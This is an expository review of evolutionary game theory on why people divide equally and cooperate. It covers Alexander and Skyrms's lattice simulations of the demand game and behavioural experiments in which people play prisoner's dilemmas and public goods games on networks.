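A population without fair players can be stable too. Modest players always get their 4 slices, while greedy players get 6 only when they meet a modest one. Both types average 4 slices when two thirds of the population is modest. A fair newcomer gets 5 slices two thirds of the time, or 3.3 on average, which is less than everyone else gets. A few fair players therefore can't spread, even though this mix wastes a fifth of the cake and an all-fair population would waste none. Claims of 3 and 7, or 2 and 8, can also form stable mixes in the same way.

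The outcome depends on the starting mix. Alexander and Skyrms ran the replicator equation from 100,000 random starting mixes of all possible claims.

| Final claims | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62.2% |
| 4 and 6 | 27.5% |
| 3 and 7 | 8.8% |
| 2 and 8 | 1.5% |
| 1 and 9 | 0.04% |

With coarser or finer slices, equal division won in 57% to 63% of runs. It was the most likely outcome, but it failed to win in more than a third of runs, so the theory is a weak explanation of why people almost always divide equally.

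Occasional random changes of claim can let fair players take over, though only after a very long time. Fair players earn more than modest ones once fewer than 20% of the population are greedy. In a population of 10,000 with the mix of players claiming 4 and 6, about 3,333 are greedy, so 1,334 of them would have to switch to 5 at the same time. The economist Peyton Young proved that, as random changes become rarer, the share of time the population spends in equal division approaches 100%. Alexander and Skyrms accept the proof but doubt that it explains much, because the expected wait is so long.

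### The same game on a lattice

Alexander and Skyrms then placed 10,000 players on a square lattice with eight neighbours each. Players added up their slices from all eight games, then all updated their strategies at the same time by best-neighbour copying. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average, whereas the replicator equation took 46 generations to settle.

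In every run that failed, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players were fair at the start. If all starting mixes of the eleven claims were equally likely, roughly one run in sixty would start with that few fair players, which means they must usually have won even in those runs.

Alexander and Skyrms varied the lattice and the copying rule separately to find out which was responsible, and ran each version 10,000 times. Under the second rule, players chose among the strategies of neighbours who had earned more than they had, with probabilities proportional to those strategies' success. In the versions with random partners, each player drew eight new "neighbours" from the whole population every generation.

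| Partners | Copying rule | Everyone claims 5 | 4 and 6 | 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | best-neighbour copying | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Lattice | in proportion to success | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Random | best-neighbour copying | 68.3% | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| Random | in proportion to success | 69.6% | 24.2% | 5.6% |

The change of partners accounts for almost the whole difference. But it alters two things, because players on the lattice have partners who are both lasting and near each other. Random networks with lasting partners, like those of Roca and colleagues, would separate the two effects.

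Alexander's *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007) extends the demand game to small-world networks, networks that limit how many neighbours a player can have, and dynamic networks, where the links change. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* proves a sufficient condition for a spatial population to end in equal shares.

### What happens at the border

When a straight border separates fair players from players who claim 4 or 6, each player on the border has five neighbours on their own side and three across it.

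| Players across the border | Fair player earns | Players across the border earn |
|---|---|---|
| All modest | 40 | 32 |
| All greedy | 25 | 0 |
| One greedy player, all others modest | 35 beside the greedy player | greedy 30, modest 32 |
| Two thirds modest, one third greedy | 35 on average | greedy 20, modest 32 on average |

Fair players earn more in every case. Even a greedy player in the best position on the border, with five modest neighbours behind it to exploit (third row), earns less than the fair players it faces. The lattice helps the fair player in the last row because five of its neighbours are certain to be fair. In a well-mixed population with the same proportions, a fair newcomer would earn only 26.7 from eight games.

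A greedy player with eight modest neighbours earns 48, more than any fair player can. Greed therefore survives where there are no fair players, but it can't spread far. All eight neighbours copy the greedy player, forming a 3×3 greedy block. The centre then earns nothing, the sides earn 18 and the corners 30, while the modest players outside the block earn 32. The eight players around the centre copy these better-paid modest neighbours, and the original greedy player is alone again.

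Alexander and Skyrms saw this kind of alternation when no player started with a claim of 5. Every claim except 4 and 6 disappeared, and the lattice switched back and forth between two patterns. When they then allowed occasional random claims, a very small clump of fair players was enough to take over the whole lattice.

The fair players don't advance quite as smoothly as the straight border suggests. A greedy player diagonally opposite the corner of a large fair block touches only one fair player. If its other seven neighbours are modest, it earns 42, and the fair player at the corner copies it. But the modest neighbours copy it too, so the corner player, now greedy, has no modest neighbours left, earns nothing and copies a fair neighbour in the next round.

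More extreme claims can briefly push back even a straight border. A player who claims 9 and has five neighbours who claim 1 earns 45 slices and converts all its neighbours, including three fair ones. The new 9-claimers then meet each other and earn too little, and within two more rounds fair players hold more ground than before. On a straight border this can happen only with claims above 8, because five successful claims must earn more than the 40 slices that a fair player earns when surrounded by other fair players.

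### How far the result depends on the set-up

Alexander and Skyrms got the same result with two copying rules, which is reassuring because the copying rule often decides the outcome in cooperation games. But neither rule lets a player copy a poorer neighbour, whereas Fermi and Moran-like copying do. The averages at the border suggest that fair players would tend to gain under those rules too. Their advantage over modest players is small, though, at 35 against 32, and Moran-like copying would favour them only weakly.

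Fairness would spread less reliably if players worked out their best reply instead of copying better-paid neighbours. A player on the border who faces three fair players does best by claiming 5 if at most one of its other neighbours is greedy and the rest are modest. With two greedy neighbours, its best reply is the modest claim of 4, which earns 32, while a claim of 5 earns 30.

The range of claims also matters, since equal division can't spread if nobody ever claims half. Finer slices reduce the difference in earnings between fair and modest players. If players can claim 4.9, a modest player on the border earns 39.2 and a fair player earns 40. Best-neighbour copying doesn't depend on the size of that gap, but fair claims would take much longer to spread under rules that do.

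A different objection concerns who meets whom. Before the lattice results appeared, Skyrms had dealt with the mix of greedy and modest players by assuming that players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. If a type makes up a share p of the population, its members meet each other with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the strength of this tendency. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) examined this assumption in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, using a version of the game with claims of one third, one half and two thirds.

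When players have no tendency to meet their own type, the mix is half modest and half greedy. Both types get a third of the cake on average, and a fair newcomer gets a quarter. At e = 0.2, the mix settles at 62.5% modest players. A fair newcomer then meets a fair player 20% of the time and a modest one 50% of the time, so it gets 35% of the cake on average, slightly more than the others. Fair players can therefore invade, and in the simulations the mix of greedy and modest players practically disappeared.

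D'Arms and colleagues object that greedy players have no reason to seek each other out. When the researchers let only fair players seek their own kind, the mix again survived from some starting points. By Skyrms's formula, a fair newcomer then gets only 30% of the cake. The researchers next made greedy players avoid each other as strongly as fair players sought each other. The set of starting points that led to the mix grew by about 67%, and it grew by a further 13% when looking for suitable partners reduced a player's payoff.

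Part of this objection doesn't apply to the lattice. Players there don't choose whom to meet, and copying by itself puts fair players next to fair players, so the modeller doesn't have to assume that like meets like. However, the model still relies on players keeping the same neighbours. A greedy player on the border who could exchange its three fair neighbours for modest ones would raise its income from 30 to as much as 48. The objection still applies where people can choose their partners, and a fixed lattice can't test it.

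The philosophers who defend these models reply that the right structure depends on history. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that bargaining with neighbours may be closer to early human cultural evolution than bargaining with strangers. *Explaining the social contract* proposes simulating the population structures in which our ancestors lived. This is reasonable, but the explanation then depends on facts about those populations that the game can't supply.

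### Does this explain why people think equal shares are just?

D'Arms and colleagues also question how often life resembles the game, since few people divide a windfall by submitting claims to a referee who takes the cake if the claims conflict. They concede that the game, read loosely, may fit many cases of cooperation, for instance where food spoils while people argue or a fight would do more harm than the food is worth. By contrast, Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, considers the game at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract.

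Skyrms had claimed that the explanation holds whether strategies spread through genes, imitation or deliberation. D'Arms and colleagues reply that the reason to expect people with the same strategy to meet differs in each case. Relatives may share genes and live close together, and people who grow up together may learn the same habits, but neither reason applies to strangers who calculate what to claim. Skyrms accepts that the replicator equation is only a starting point and that a result matters more if it survives changes to the dynamics. The lattice results hold under two forms of copying, but this is far from showing that they hold under any process.

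Even if equal claims do spread, people might make them out of habit, with no thought of justice. D'Arms and colleagues mention "substantial doubts" on this point but set them aside, referring to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued in 1982 that evolutionary accounts should explain moral sentiments about justice instead of particular principles. The players on Alexander and Skyrms's lattice have no moral sentiments, such as resentment of a greedy neighbour, and would copy a claim of 6 as readily as a claim of 5 if it yielded more cake.

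Alexander bases his case on more than the simulations. According to a passage Gintis quotes in a review of *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, the book combines evolutionary game theory with work that connects psychology and economics and with the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how people decide with limited information and thought. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* uses the work of the economist Ken Binmore to pursue a separate dispute over whether evolutionary models can also be used to work out how people ought to divide things.

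A model can include the sentiments by letting preferences evolve instead of claims. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026), compared selfish players with players who dislike unequal outcomes, even those that favour themselves. Pairs played the demand game for 50 rounds with claims of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and each player chose the claim that best suited its preferences, given its partner's earlier claims. Preferences spread according to the slices players collected, not how satisfied the players were.

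Players who disliked inequality collected more cake than selfish players did, whichever type of partner they faced. Against a selfish partner, they averaged 236 slices, compared with 228 for selfish players. Against a partner who disliked inequality, they averaged 234, compared with 223 for selfish players. Two players who disliked inequality settled on compatible claims after about three rounds, whereas two selfish players took about six and wasted more cake before they settled. In simulations of 1,000 populations of 200, the dislike of inequality took over in 990.

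This comes closer to what Gibbard asked for, since it explains an attitude. It works without a lattice, so it doesn't show that people acquired the attitude by copying neighbours. Torsell also notes that the model has only two types of preference and one game, and that a dislike of inequality might be a handicap in other games. Even in this game, when the claims were 4, 5 and 6, the advantage shrank to one slice in 50 rounds against a partner who disliked inequality and disappeared against a selfish one.

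## Experiments with people playing on networks

In the models described so far, players follow an assumed copying rule. Experimenters have put people on the same kinds of lattices and networks, let them choose freely, and recorded their choices. These experiments can test separately whether fixed neighbours raise cooperation and whether people copy neighbours who earn more.

In most of these experiments, participants sit at computers, and a program assigns each of them a position on a virtual lattice without revealing who their neighbours are. In every round, they choose one action, which applies to all their neighbours, and earn the sum of the payoffs. They then see what each neighbour did and earned. In a control condition, the program moves everyone to a new position after each round, so people have the same number of neighbours but rarely meet the same ones again.

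Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured how people change strategy on small lattices (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010). Later papers call this the Plön experiment, after the German town where the group worked. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues used a larger lattice in Madrid and followed Nowak and May's model as closely as they could (*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, 2010). Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 students from 42 schools in the region around Zaragoza and put about half of them on a lattice and half on a network with hubs (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues analysed the lattice data from all three experiments together (*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, 2014). Grujić and Lenaerts tested directly for copying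 in a further experiment in Brussels (*Do people imitate when making decisions?*, 2020).

The table covers the conditions with fixed neighbours. T and S are on the same scale as before.

| Experiment | People | Neighbours | Rounds | T | S | Cooperation at start | Cooperation at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 240, in 15 groups of 16 | 4 | 25 | 1.5 | −0.5 | about 70% | about 15% |
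| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 47 | 1.43 | 0 | over 50% | 20–30% |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 625 | 4 | 51 | 1.43 | 0 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Zaragoza, hubs | 604 | 2 to 16 | 51 | 1.43 | 0 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Brussels | 144, in 9 groups of 16 | 4 | 50 | 1.25 | −0.25 | about 50% | 30–40% |

In every experiment cooperation fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero. It started highest and ended lowest in Plön. The high start may be due to the instructions, which called the actions cooperative and non-cooperative, whereas the Spanish experiments labelled them with colours. The payoffs may explain the low end. In Madrid and Zaragoza, a player surrounded by defectors earned nothing with either action, whereas in Plön cooperating always reduced a player's earnings.

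### Fixed and changing neighbours

In Plön, another 160 people in ten groups played with neighbours who changed every round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found no significant difference between these groups and those with fixed neighbours in the level of cooperation, how fast it fell or what people earned. Median earnings were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. The comparison is the cleanest available because each participant took part in only one condition. But a lattice of 16 players has little room for clusters, since a 3×3 block of cooperators would fill more than half of it.

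The Madrid lattice was large enough for clusters, but its control was weaker because the same 169 people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing neighbours, and finally 58 with new fixed neighbours. Cooperation stayed at around 20% in the middle part, which could reflect either the changing neighbours or what people had learned in the first part. The third part helps to separate these explanations. Cooperation started at 32%, so some people evidently tried to revive it once their neighbours were fixed again, but it soon fell back to roughly its level in the middle part.

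The Zaragoza experiment tested whether hubs increase cooperation among people, as they do greatly in simulations with proportional imitation. Cooperation followed almost the same path on the hub network as on the lattice, and the distributions of individual cooperation rates were statistically indistinguishable. People with many neighbours didn't cooperate noticeably more or less than people with few, although there were too few hubs to measure this precisely.

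The way the screen displayed earnings makes this a weaker test of the simulations. It showed each neighbour's average earnings per neighbour, multiplied by the viewer's own number of neighbours, so that participants couldn't guess how many neighbours others had. A cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, eight of whom cooperated, earned 56 points, but a player with four neighbours saw only 14. Participants never saw the large totals that let hubs spread cooperation in simulations. The experiment therefore shows that hubs don't help when people see earnings per neighbour, but leaves open whether people would copy a hub that visibly earned four times as much as they did.

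Experiments with other networks and games gave similar results. Cassar found in 2007 that cooperation was hard to reach on several kinds of small network. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had people play public goods games online. They found that the shape of the network had no significant effect, and they saw no sign that cooperation spreads from person to person. Fowler and Christakis reported in 2010 that it spreads up to three steps, but they used data from an experiment in which groups changed after every round. Suri and Watts point out that in such data the "distance" between two people is partly the distance between a person and their own past.

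Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues say that simulations led them to expect high cooperation with their payoffs. That expectation holds for best-neighbour copying. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors in the Madrid experiment, a cooperator would have earned 35 cents and the defector opposite 30, so cooperators should have advanced. When Grujić and colleagues ran Nowak and May's rule on a lattice of the same size with the same payoffs, either nearly everyone ended up cooperating or nobody did, depending on the start. But under proportional imitation or Fermi copying with four neighbours, cooperators die out at a T of 1.43 when S is 0, so people on the Zaragoza lattice cooperated more than those rules would lead one to expect. Researchers therefore can't tell from the level of cooperation alone whether people copy, and have had to look at individual decisions.

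### Apparent copying of the best-paid neighbour

In Madrid and Plön, more than 70% of actions matched what the highest earner in the neighbourhood had done in the previous round, but this doesn't show that people copy their best-paid neighbour. People have only two actions to choose from, and the highest earner is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects is likely to look like a copier. If people defect 75% of the time and the highest earner defects in 95% of neighbourhoods, the two will match 72.5% of the time even if nobody looks at anyone's earnings.

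Grujić and colleagues estimated how much apparent copying would arise by chance in the Madrid experiment. They kept each participant's sequence of actions but randomly reassigned the participants' positions on the lattice a thousand times. The shuffled data contained about as much apparent copying as the real data. In a questionnaire after the experiment, no participant claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

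When Grujić and colleagues applied the same test to the Plön data in their 2012 reanalysis, they did find slightly more copying than chance would produce, and the difference was statistically significant. Some people may therefore copy the highest earner some of the time. Best-neighbour copying, however, sustains clusters of cooperators only if nearly everyone follows the rule nearly always.

### Trying what no neighbour is doing

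Under all five copying rules, a player whose neighbours all share its strategy, whether cooperation or defection, keeps that strategy because there is nothing else to copy. Traulsen and colleagues used these situations to measure how often people change strategy spontaneously, and found that they do so more often than many models assume. In the 2014 reanalysis, the rate in Plön was around 30%, and it fell as the game went on but remained substantial.

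Such frequent changes break up clusters. If each player independently has a 30% chance of switching in a given round, a 2×2 block of cooperators stays intact through that round only 24% of the time, and a 3×3 block 4% of the time.

Grujić and colleagues ran simulations in 2012 based on the Plön data. When simulated players always copied their best-paid neighbour, cooperators on a large lattice formed clusters and spread. When the players also made random choices as often as the data implied, cooperation was no higher with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. The same was true when players followed a version of Fermi copying fitted to the data.

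These changes of strategy may be deliberate. Someone who cooperates among defectors may be trying to restart cooperation, and someone who defects among cooperators may be exploiting them. Many participants in Madrid said in the questionnaire that they had aimed for a better result for everyone.

### Moody conditional cooperation

In the Madrid experiment, people's choices depended on their own and their neighbours' actions in the previous round. Grujić and colleagues named this pattern moody conditional cooperation, where "moody" refers to the influence of a person's own last action. Economists already used "conditional cooperators" for people in public goods experiments who contribute more when others do.

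People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the third part of the Madrid experiment, their probability of cooperating again was above 50% when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate however many neighbours had, and slightly less likely when more had. In the Brussels data, a person's own last action mattered far more than the neighbours' actions. Having cooperated raised the probability of cooperating again by about 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour added about 3.

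Some players in the Madrid experiment hardly reacted to their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues classed players as mostly cooperating or mostly defecting if they made that choice more than two thirds of the time, regardless of how many neighbours had cooperated.

| Type of player | First part, fixed neighbours | Middle part, changing neighbours | Third part, fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
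| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

A simulation in which everyone was an average moody conditional cooperator gave roughly the right level of cooperation, 28% for the first part and 22% for the third, but the simulated players' earnings were far too similar. The simulated earnings matched the real ones only when Grujić and colleagues included all five types of player in the numbers found in the experiment.

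These differences between people make the influence of mood harder to measure. Suppose half the population cooperates in 80% of rounds and the other half in 10%, whatever happens around them. Someone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half and will cooperate again with probability 72%, compared with 23% for someone who has just defected. A mixture of fixed habits can therefore look like mood. Moving people around the lattice can't rule this out, because it leaves each person's sequence of actions intact. Grujić and colleagues still found the pattern after setting aside the four groups with fixed habits, so those groups can't fully explain it, but smaller differences among the remaining people may account for part of it.

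The evidence that people react to their neighbours is stronger. When the researchers moved people to random positions, the link between a person's choice and the number of cooperating neighbours disappeared, as it would if people had been responding to their actual neighbours.

It is less certain whether this reaction is reciprocity. In Madrid, the reaction changed when people got new neighbours every round. Those who had just cooperated were then less likely to cooperate again if more of their previous neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues concluded that people had been repaying particular neighbours, which is pointless if those neighbours are about to leave. In Plön, however, people reacted in the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed. They may have been responding to how cooperative people seemed in general. The Madrid participants had already played 47 rounds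 when their neighbours began to change, so experience could explain the difference between the experiments.

### Actions or earnings

Moody conditional cooperation does not depend on what neighbours earn. In the Plön experiment, though, people's behaviour also fitted Fermi copying well. People were more likely to switch the further their earnings were behind those of the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice.

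Players could produce this pattern without comparing earnings, by responding only to how many of their neighbours cooperated. With the Plön payoffs, a cooperator earned 3 units if one neighbour cooperated and 9 if three did, so cooperators with more cooperating neighbours were less far behind. These cooperators would also switch less often if they were responding only to their neighbours' cooperation.

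In 2014 Grujić and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing only people with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Within these groups, the earnings gap no longer predicted who would switch. Simulated moody conditional cooperators, who ignore earnings, showed the same apparent link between earnings and switching as the real players. Simulated players who used Fermi copying did not reproduce moody conditional cooperation. Fermi copying also fitted the data from Madrid and Zaragoza poorly.

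Grujić and colleagues concluded that people playing a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice don't seem to consider their neighbours' earnings. There is good evidence that earnings matter less than neighbours' actions, but weaker evidence that they don't matter at all, because splitting the data by the number of cooperating neighbours leaves fewer decisions in each group, and a moderate effect could go unnoticed.

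### Why the network stops mattering

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) predicted the Zaragoza result. Network reciprocity is the support that fixed neighbours give to cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on lattices and networks with hubs as in a well-mixed population.

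A simplified version shows why. Suppose that people who have just cooperated do so again with probability 0.4 + 0.4y, where y is the share of their neighbours who cooperated, and that people who have just defected cooperate with probability 0.2. In a well-mixed population, y equals the overall share of cooperators, x, so the share in the next round is

x(0.4 + 0.4x) + 0.2(1 − x).

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 46%, then 38%, then 33%, and settles at 29%. This resembles the rapid early decline in the experiments, though the decline there took longer.

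Neither the payoffs nor the number of neighbours appears in this formula. A network can affect the result only by clustering cooperators, so that y is larger than x for them. Even then the effect is small. If the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours is always 5 percentage points higher than in the population, cooperation settles at 30% instead of 29%. Under best-neighbour copying, clusters are sustained because players compare earnings, which moody conditional cooperators never do.

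The published model does not explain why cooperation in Zaragoza kept falling slowly after the early drop. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some moody conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors. The number of people who rarely or never cooperated grew during the experiment, which supports this explanation.

Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) looked for a simpler process that might produce moody conditional cooperation. In *Social imitation versus strategic choice, or consensus versus cooperation*, they simulated players who sometimes copied a random neighbour and otherwise copied the best-paid one, and they concluded that such a mixture may explain the pattern. Someone who copies a random neighbour cooperates more often when more neighbours do, so people may have been copying each other after all, but with little regard to earnings. The mixture can't explain the spontaneous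 changes in Plön, however, because neither kind of copying changes a player whose neighbours are all doing the same thing as that player.

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) modelled players whose reactions to their neighbours changed over time under several rules. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked well for them, reproduced all the experimental results. The results can therefore be explained without anyone looking at a neighbour's earnings, although this does not prove that people learn by reinforcement.

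### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

In the Plön, Madrid and Zaragoza experiments, everyone could see what their neighbours earned, so researchers could only infer whether the information mattered. Grujić and Lenaerts varied this information in Brussels, where 80 people saw their neighbours' actions and earnings and 64 saw only the actions.

People who could see earnings reacted to them. In Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, someone who earned as much as the neighbours had about a 29% chance of switching to the other action, whether or not they could see earnings. When the neighbours were 10 points (20 cents) ahead, the chance rose to about 44% for people who could see this and 35% for those who couldn't. The rise to 35% probably comes from the neighbours' actions, as in the reanalysis of the Plön data, since these people had no displayed earnings to compare. The difference between 35% and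 44% is evidence that people also copied better-paid neighbours.

This copying did not help cooperation. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both conditions, so looking at earnings mostly gave people a reason to defect. In the regression, seeing earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28%, but when Grujić and Lenaerts compared how often each person cooperated, the two conditions didn't differ significantly.

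The regressions probably overstate how certain these effects are, because they treat every decision as independent, although each person made 50 and neighbours influenced each other. With only nine groups, a couple of unusually uncooperative groups could account for much of the difference. Grujić and Lenaerts also acknowledge that people may have reacted emotionally to falling behind, without meaning to imitate anyone.

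An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no such effect. They showed some people each neighbour's earnings and others only the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. Grujić and Lenaerts point out that both groups could see that defection paid better, so both had enough information to copy the more successful strategy.

### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues obtained a result more favourable to cooperation in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They varied the number of neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c. Cooperation remained high and stable on fixed networks when b/c was larger than the number of neighbours, which is also the condition for cooperation to be favoured by the death-birth rule under weak selection. It declined when b/c was smaller or when neighbours changed. Grujić and Lenaerts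 report that another group confirmed the finding in 2018.

This could explain why some earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed neighbours. The payoffs in Plön were those of a donation game with b/c = 3, but each person had four neighbours. The Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs do not form a donation game, but the formula that Grujić and Lenaerts use gives an equivalent ratio of 17/3, or about 5.7. That is too low for the eight neighbours in Madrid, but high enough for the four on the Zaragoza lattice.

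Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with b/c = 5 for their own experiment, where everyone had four neighbours. They expected 45% to 60% of actions to be cooperative but found only 30% to 40%, and suggested that the condition may need revision. However, the simple condition applies to large populations, and the exact formula for finite populations gives a much higher threshold in a group of 16.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours | Exact threshold for this group size |
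|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Madrid | 5.7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 5.7 | 4 | 4.04 |
| Brussels | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The exact formula requires a ratio above 5 for groups as small as those in Brussels, so low cooperation there doesn't contradict the theory. The Zaragoza lattice is a more serious counterexample, because it met the condition comfortably and had 625 players, yet cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30%. One possible reason is that its payoffs matched a ratio of 5.7 only in the weak-selection formula. In a donation game, a cooperator gives up the same amount whatever the neighbour does. In Zaragoza, a cooperator earned 3 points less than a defector would from each neighbour who cooperated, and the same from each who defected. People who don't follow the copying rule behind the formula may respond differently to the two games.

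The length of the game could also matter, because a slow decline may look like stability in a short experiment. In Brussels, cooperation took about ten rounds to fall from 50% to around 30%, and in Zaragoza it was still falling slowly after the first rapid drop.

People may not be copying better-paid neighbours even where cooperation is stable, because reciprocity can produce the same condition. Suppose everyone cooperates with a probability equal to the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the last round. A player with k neighbours pays kc to cooperate. Each neighbour then sees one more cooperator among its own k neighbours, so its probability of cooperating rises by 1/k. Together the k neighbours return one extra gift on average, worth b. The player therefore gets back more in the next round than it paid if b is greater than kc, or b/c is greater than k, although nobody has looked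 at anyone's earnings. Changing the neighbours every round prevents this return as well as the clustering that copying needs, so this control can't separate the two explanations.

In Brussels, each additional cooperator made a neighbour only about 2.7 percentage points more likely to cooperate, whereas this calculation assumes 25. Cooperators gave up 4 points per round and got back about 0.5 points in the next one. Reciprocity was therefore far too weak to make up for this loss, which fits the finding that defectors earned more. An experiment could distinguish copying from reciprocity by combining the two designs, with b/c well above the exact threshold and neighbours' earnings visible to only some groups.

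### Short games, small stakes and few groups

People in these experiments played between 25 and 60 rounds at a time, while Roca and colleagues ran their simulations for 10,000. In some simulations, the recovery after the early collapse can take longer than an experiment lasts. More rounds alone would probably not have produced clusters in Plön or Madrid, because people changed strategy often and copied little. But the experiments can't show what people would do after months with the same neighbours.

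The stakes were also small. In Brussels, cooperating with all four neighbours cost 8 cents per round. People may experiment more freely when a mistake costs so little, and frequent experimenting is one of the main reasons clusters can't form. Larger payments might make people more careful, or more attentive to what others earn.

The number of participants overstates the amount of independent evidence. The 625 people on the Zaragoza lattice all influenced each other, directly or indirectly, so they provide only one run of that condition. The Plön experiment had 15 independent groups with fixed neighbours, but each contained only 16 people. Nearly all the participants were students. In Zaragoza, the computer chose about 10% of the actions because people did not decide within 20 seconds.

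Participants in these experiments also had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't retaliate against a defector without defecting against their cooperative neighbours as well. They couldn't change neighbours either. In their 2014 reanalysis, Grujić and colleagues cite other experiments in which cooperation did emerge when people could change partners often.

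## Experiments on what people look at before they copy

In most of the lattice experiments, people saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. Other experiments have let people choose what to look at, or have shown different groups different information. These experiments use small groups without a lattice, in which everyone's choice affects everyone else. Because cooperators cannot form clusters, these experiments isolate the act of copying successful people.

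### Paying to see what others did or earned

In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) had 200 people, mostly students, play several games in groups of five. In the social dilemma, a cooperator paid 20 points and everyone in the group, including the cooperator, received 12. This is a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and 100 points were worth one euro. The computer also added a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 points, to each person's earnings. Without that random amount, earnings were as follows.

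| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 36 |
| 4 | 28 | 48 |
| 5 | 40 | – |

Within any mixed group, defectors earn 20 points more than cooperators. But a cooperator who switches to defection gains only 8 points, for example from 28 to 36, because the group loses a contribution. Anyone who judges by other people's earnings will therefore think defection pays better than it does. However, because of the random amounts, a cooperator still outearns a defector in the same group about 24% of the time.

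Before each round except the first, people could pay 2 points to see facts about the previous round. Each fact was one group member's choice or earnings, and the limit was four, so nobody could see everyone's choices and earnings. In 86.7% of cases, people asked either for the choices of all four others or for both the choice and the earnings of two of them. Van den Berg and colleagues call people who mostly ask for choices frequency-based learners, and those who mostly ask for both choices and earnings success-based learners.

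Participants also played a coordination game, in which they earned more by matching the others, and an evasion game, in which they earned more by doing the opposite. Most people stuck to one kind of information across the games. Of the 145 who asked for information in all three, 69 always preferred choices and 23 always preferred earnings.

A month later, 160 of the participants came back, and the researchers grouped them by learning habit. Of the 32 new groups, 16 contained frequency-based learners, 8 contained success-based learners and 8 were mixed. The researchers kept the same games but made all amounts 1.5 times as large and changed the story from planting crops to investing, so that people wouldn't just repeat a remembered routine. Most participants still kept their learning habits.

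Groups of frequency-based learners cooperated more than groups of success-based learners (P = 0.013), with mixed groups in between. An analysis of variance across all three kinds of group was also significant (F = 4.772, P = 0.016). The frequency-based groups also earned more, but this is hardly separate evidence because average earnings in this game are proportional to the share of cooperators.

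In the first round, before anyone could see anything, the two kinds of learner cooperated almost equally often, at rates of 0.362 and 0.350 (P = 0.839). They diverged only once they had information to look at. This is good evidence that frequency-based learners are not much kinder to begin with, but with 80 people in one category and 40 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points. People also chose which information to look at. Those who chose earnings may care more about being ahead of others, and that might affect their choices only after they have seen somebody ahead of them.

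The success-based groups were also mixed. They had 40 places, but only 23 people had preferred to look at earnings in all three games, so at least 17 places went to people with a less consistent preference. Groups made up entirely of consistent success-based learners might have cooperated even less.

### How the information changed the next choice

Van den Berg and colleagues then looked at what people did right after seeing each kind of information. People who saw earnings were more likely to switch the further their own earnings were behind those of group members who had made the opposite choice, and this effect was equally strong for cooperators and defectors. If the difference was small, most people repeated their previous choice. Apart from this inertia, the pattern is close to the copying rules in the models.

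Among people who saw only choices, those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of the others had cooperated. Those who had just defected switched to cooperation 35% of the time, however many others had cooperated. This resembles the moody conditional cooperation that Grujić and colleagues found in Madrid, although defectors there became slightly less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had.

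In models of conformism, people disproportionately copy the more common choice, whichever it is, so groups become uniform. Here defectors ignored the majority and groups stayed at intermediate levels of cooperation, so these people were not conformists in the usual sense.

The researchers simulated groups of five, each with only one kind of learner, to check whether these reactions could account for the difference between groups. Simulated players looked at others 36% of the time, as real players had, and then reacted as the data implied. The rest of the time, they cooperated with probability 63% if they had just cooperated and 16% if they had just defected. In 100,000 runs from each possible start, frequency-based groups cooperated more. The two kinds of simulated player differed only in how they used information, so the result does not require differences in kindness.

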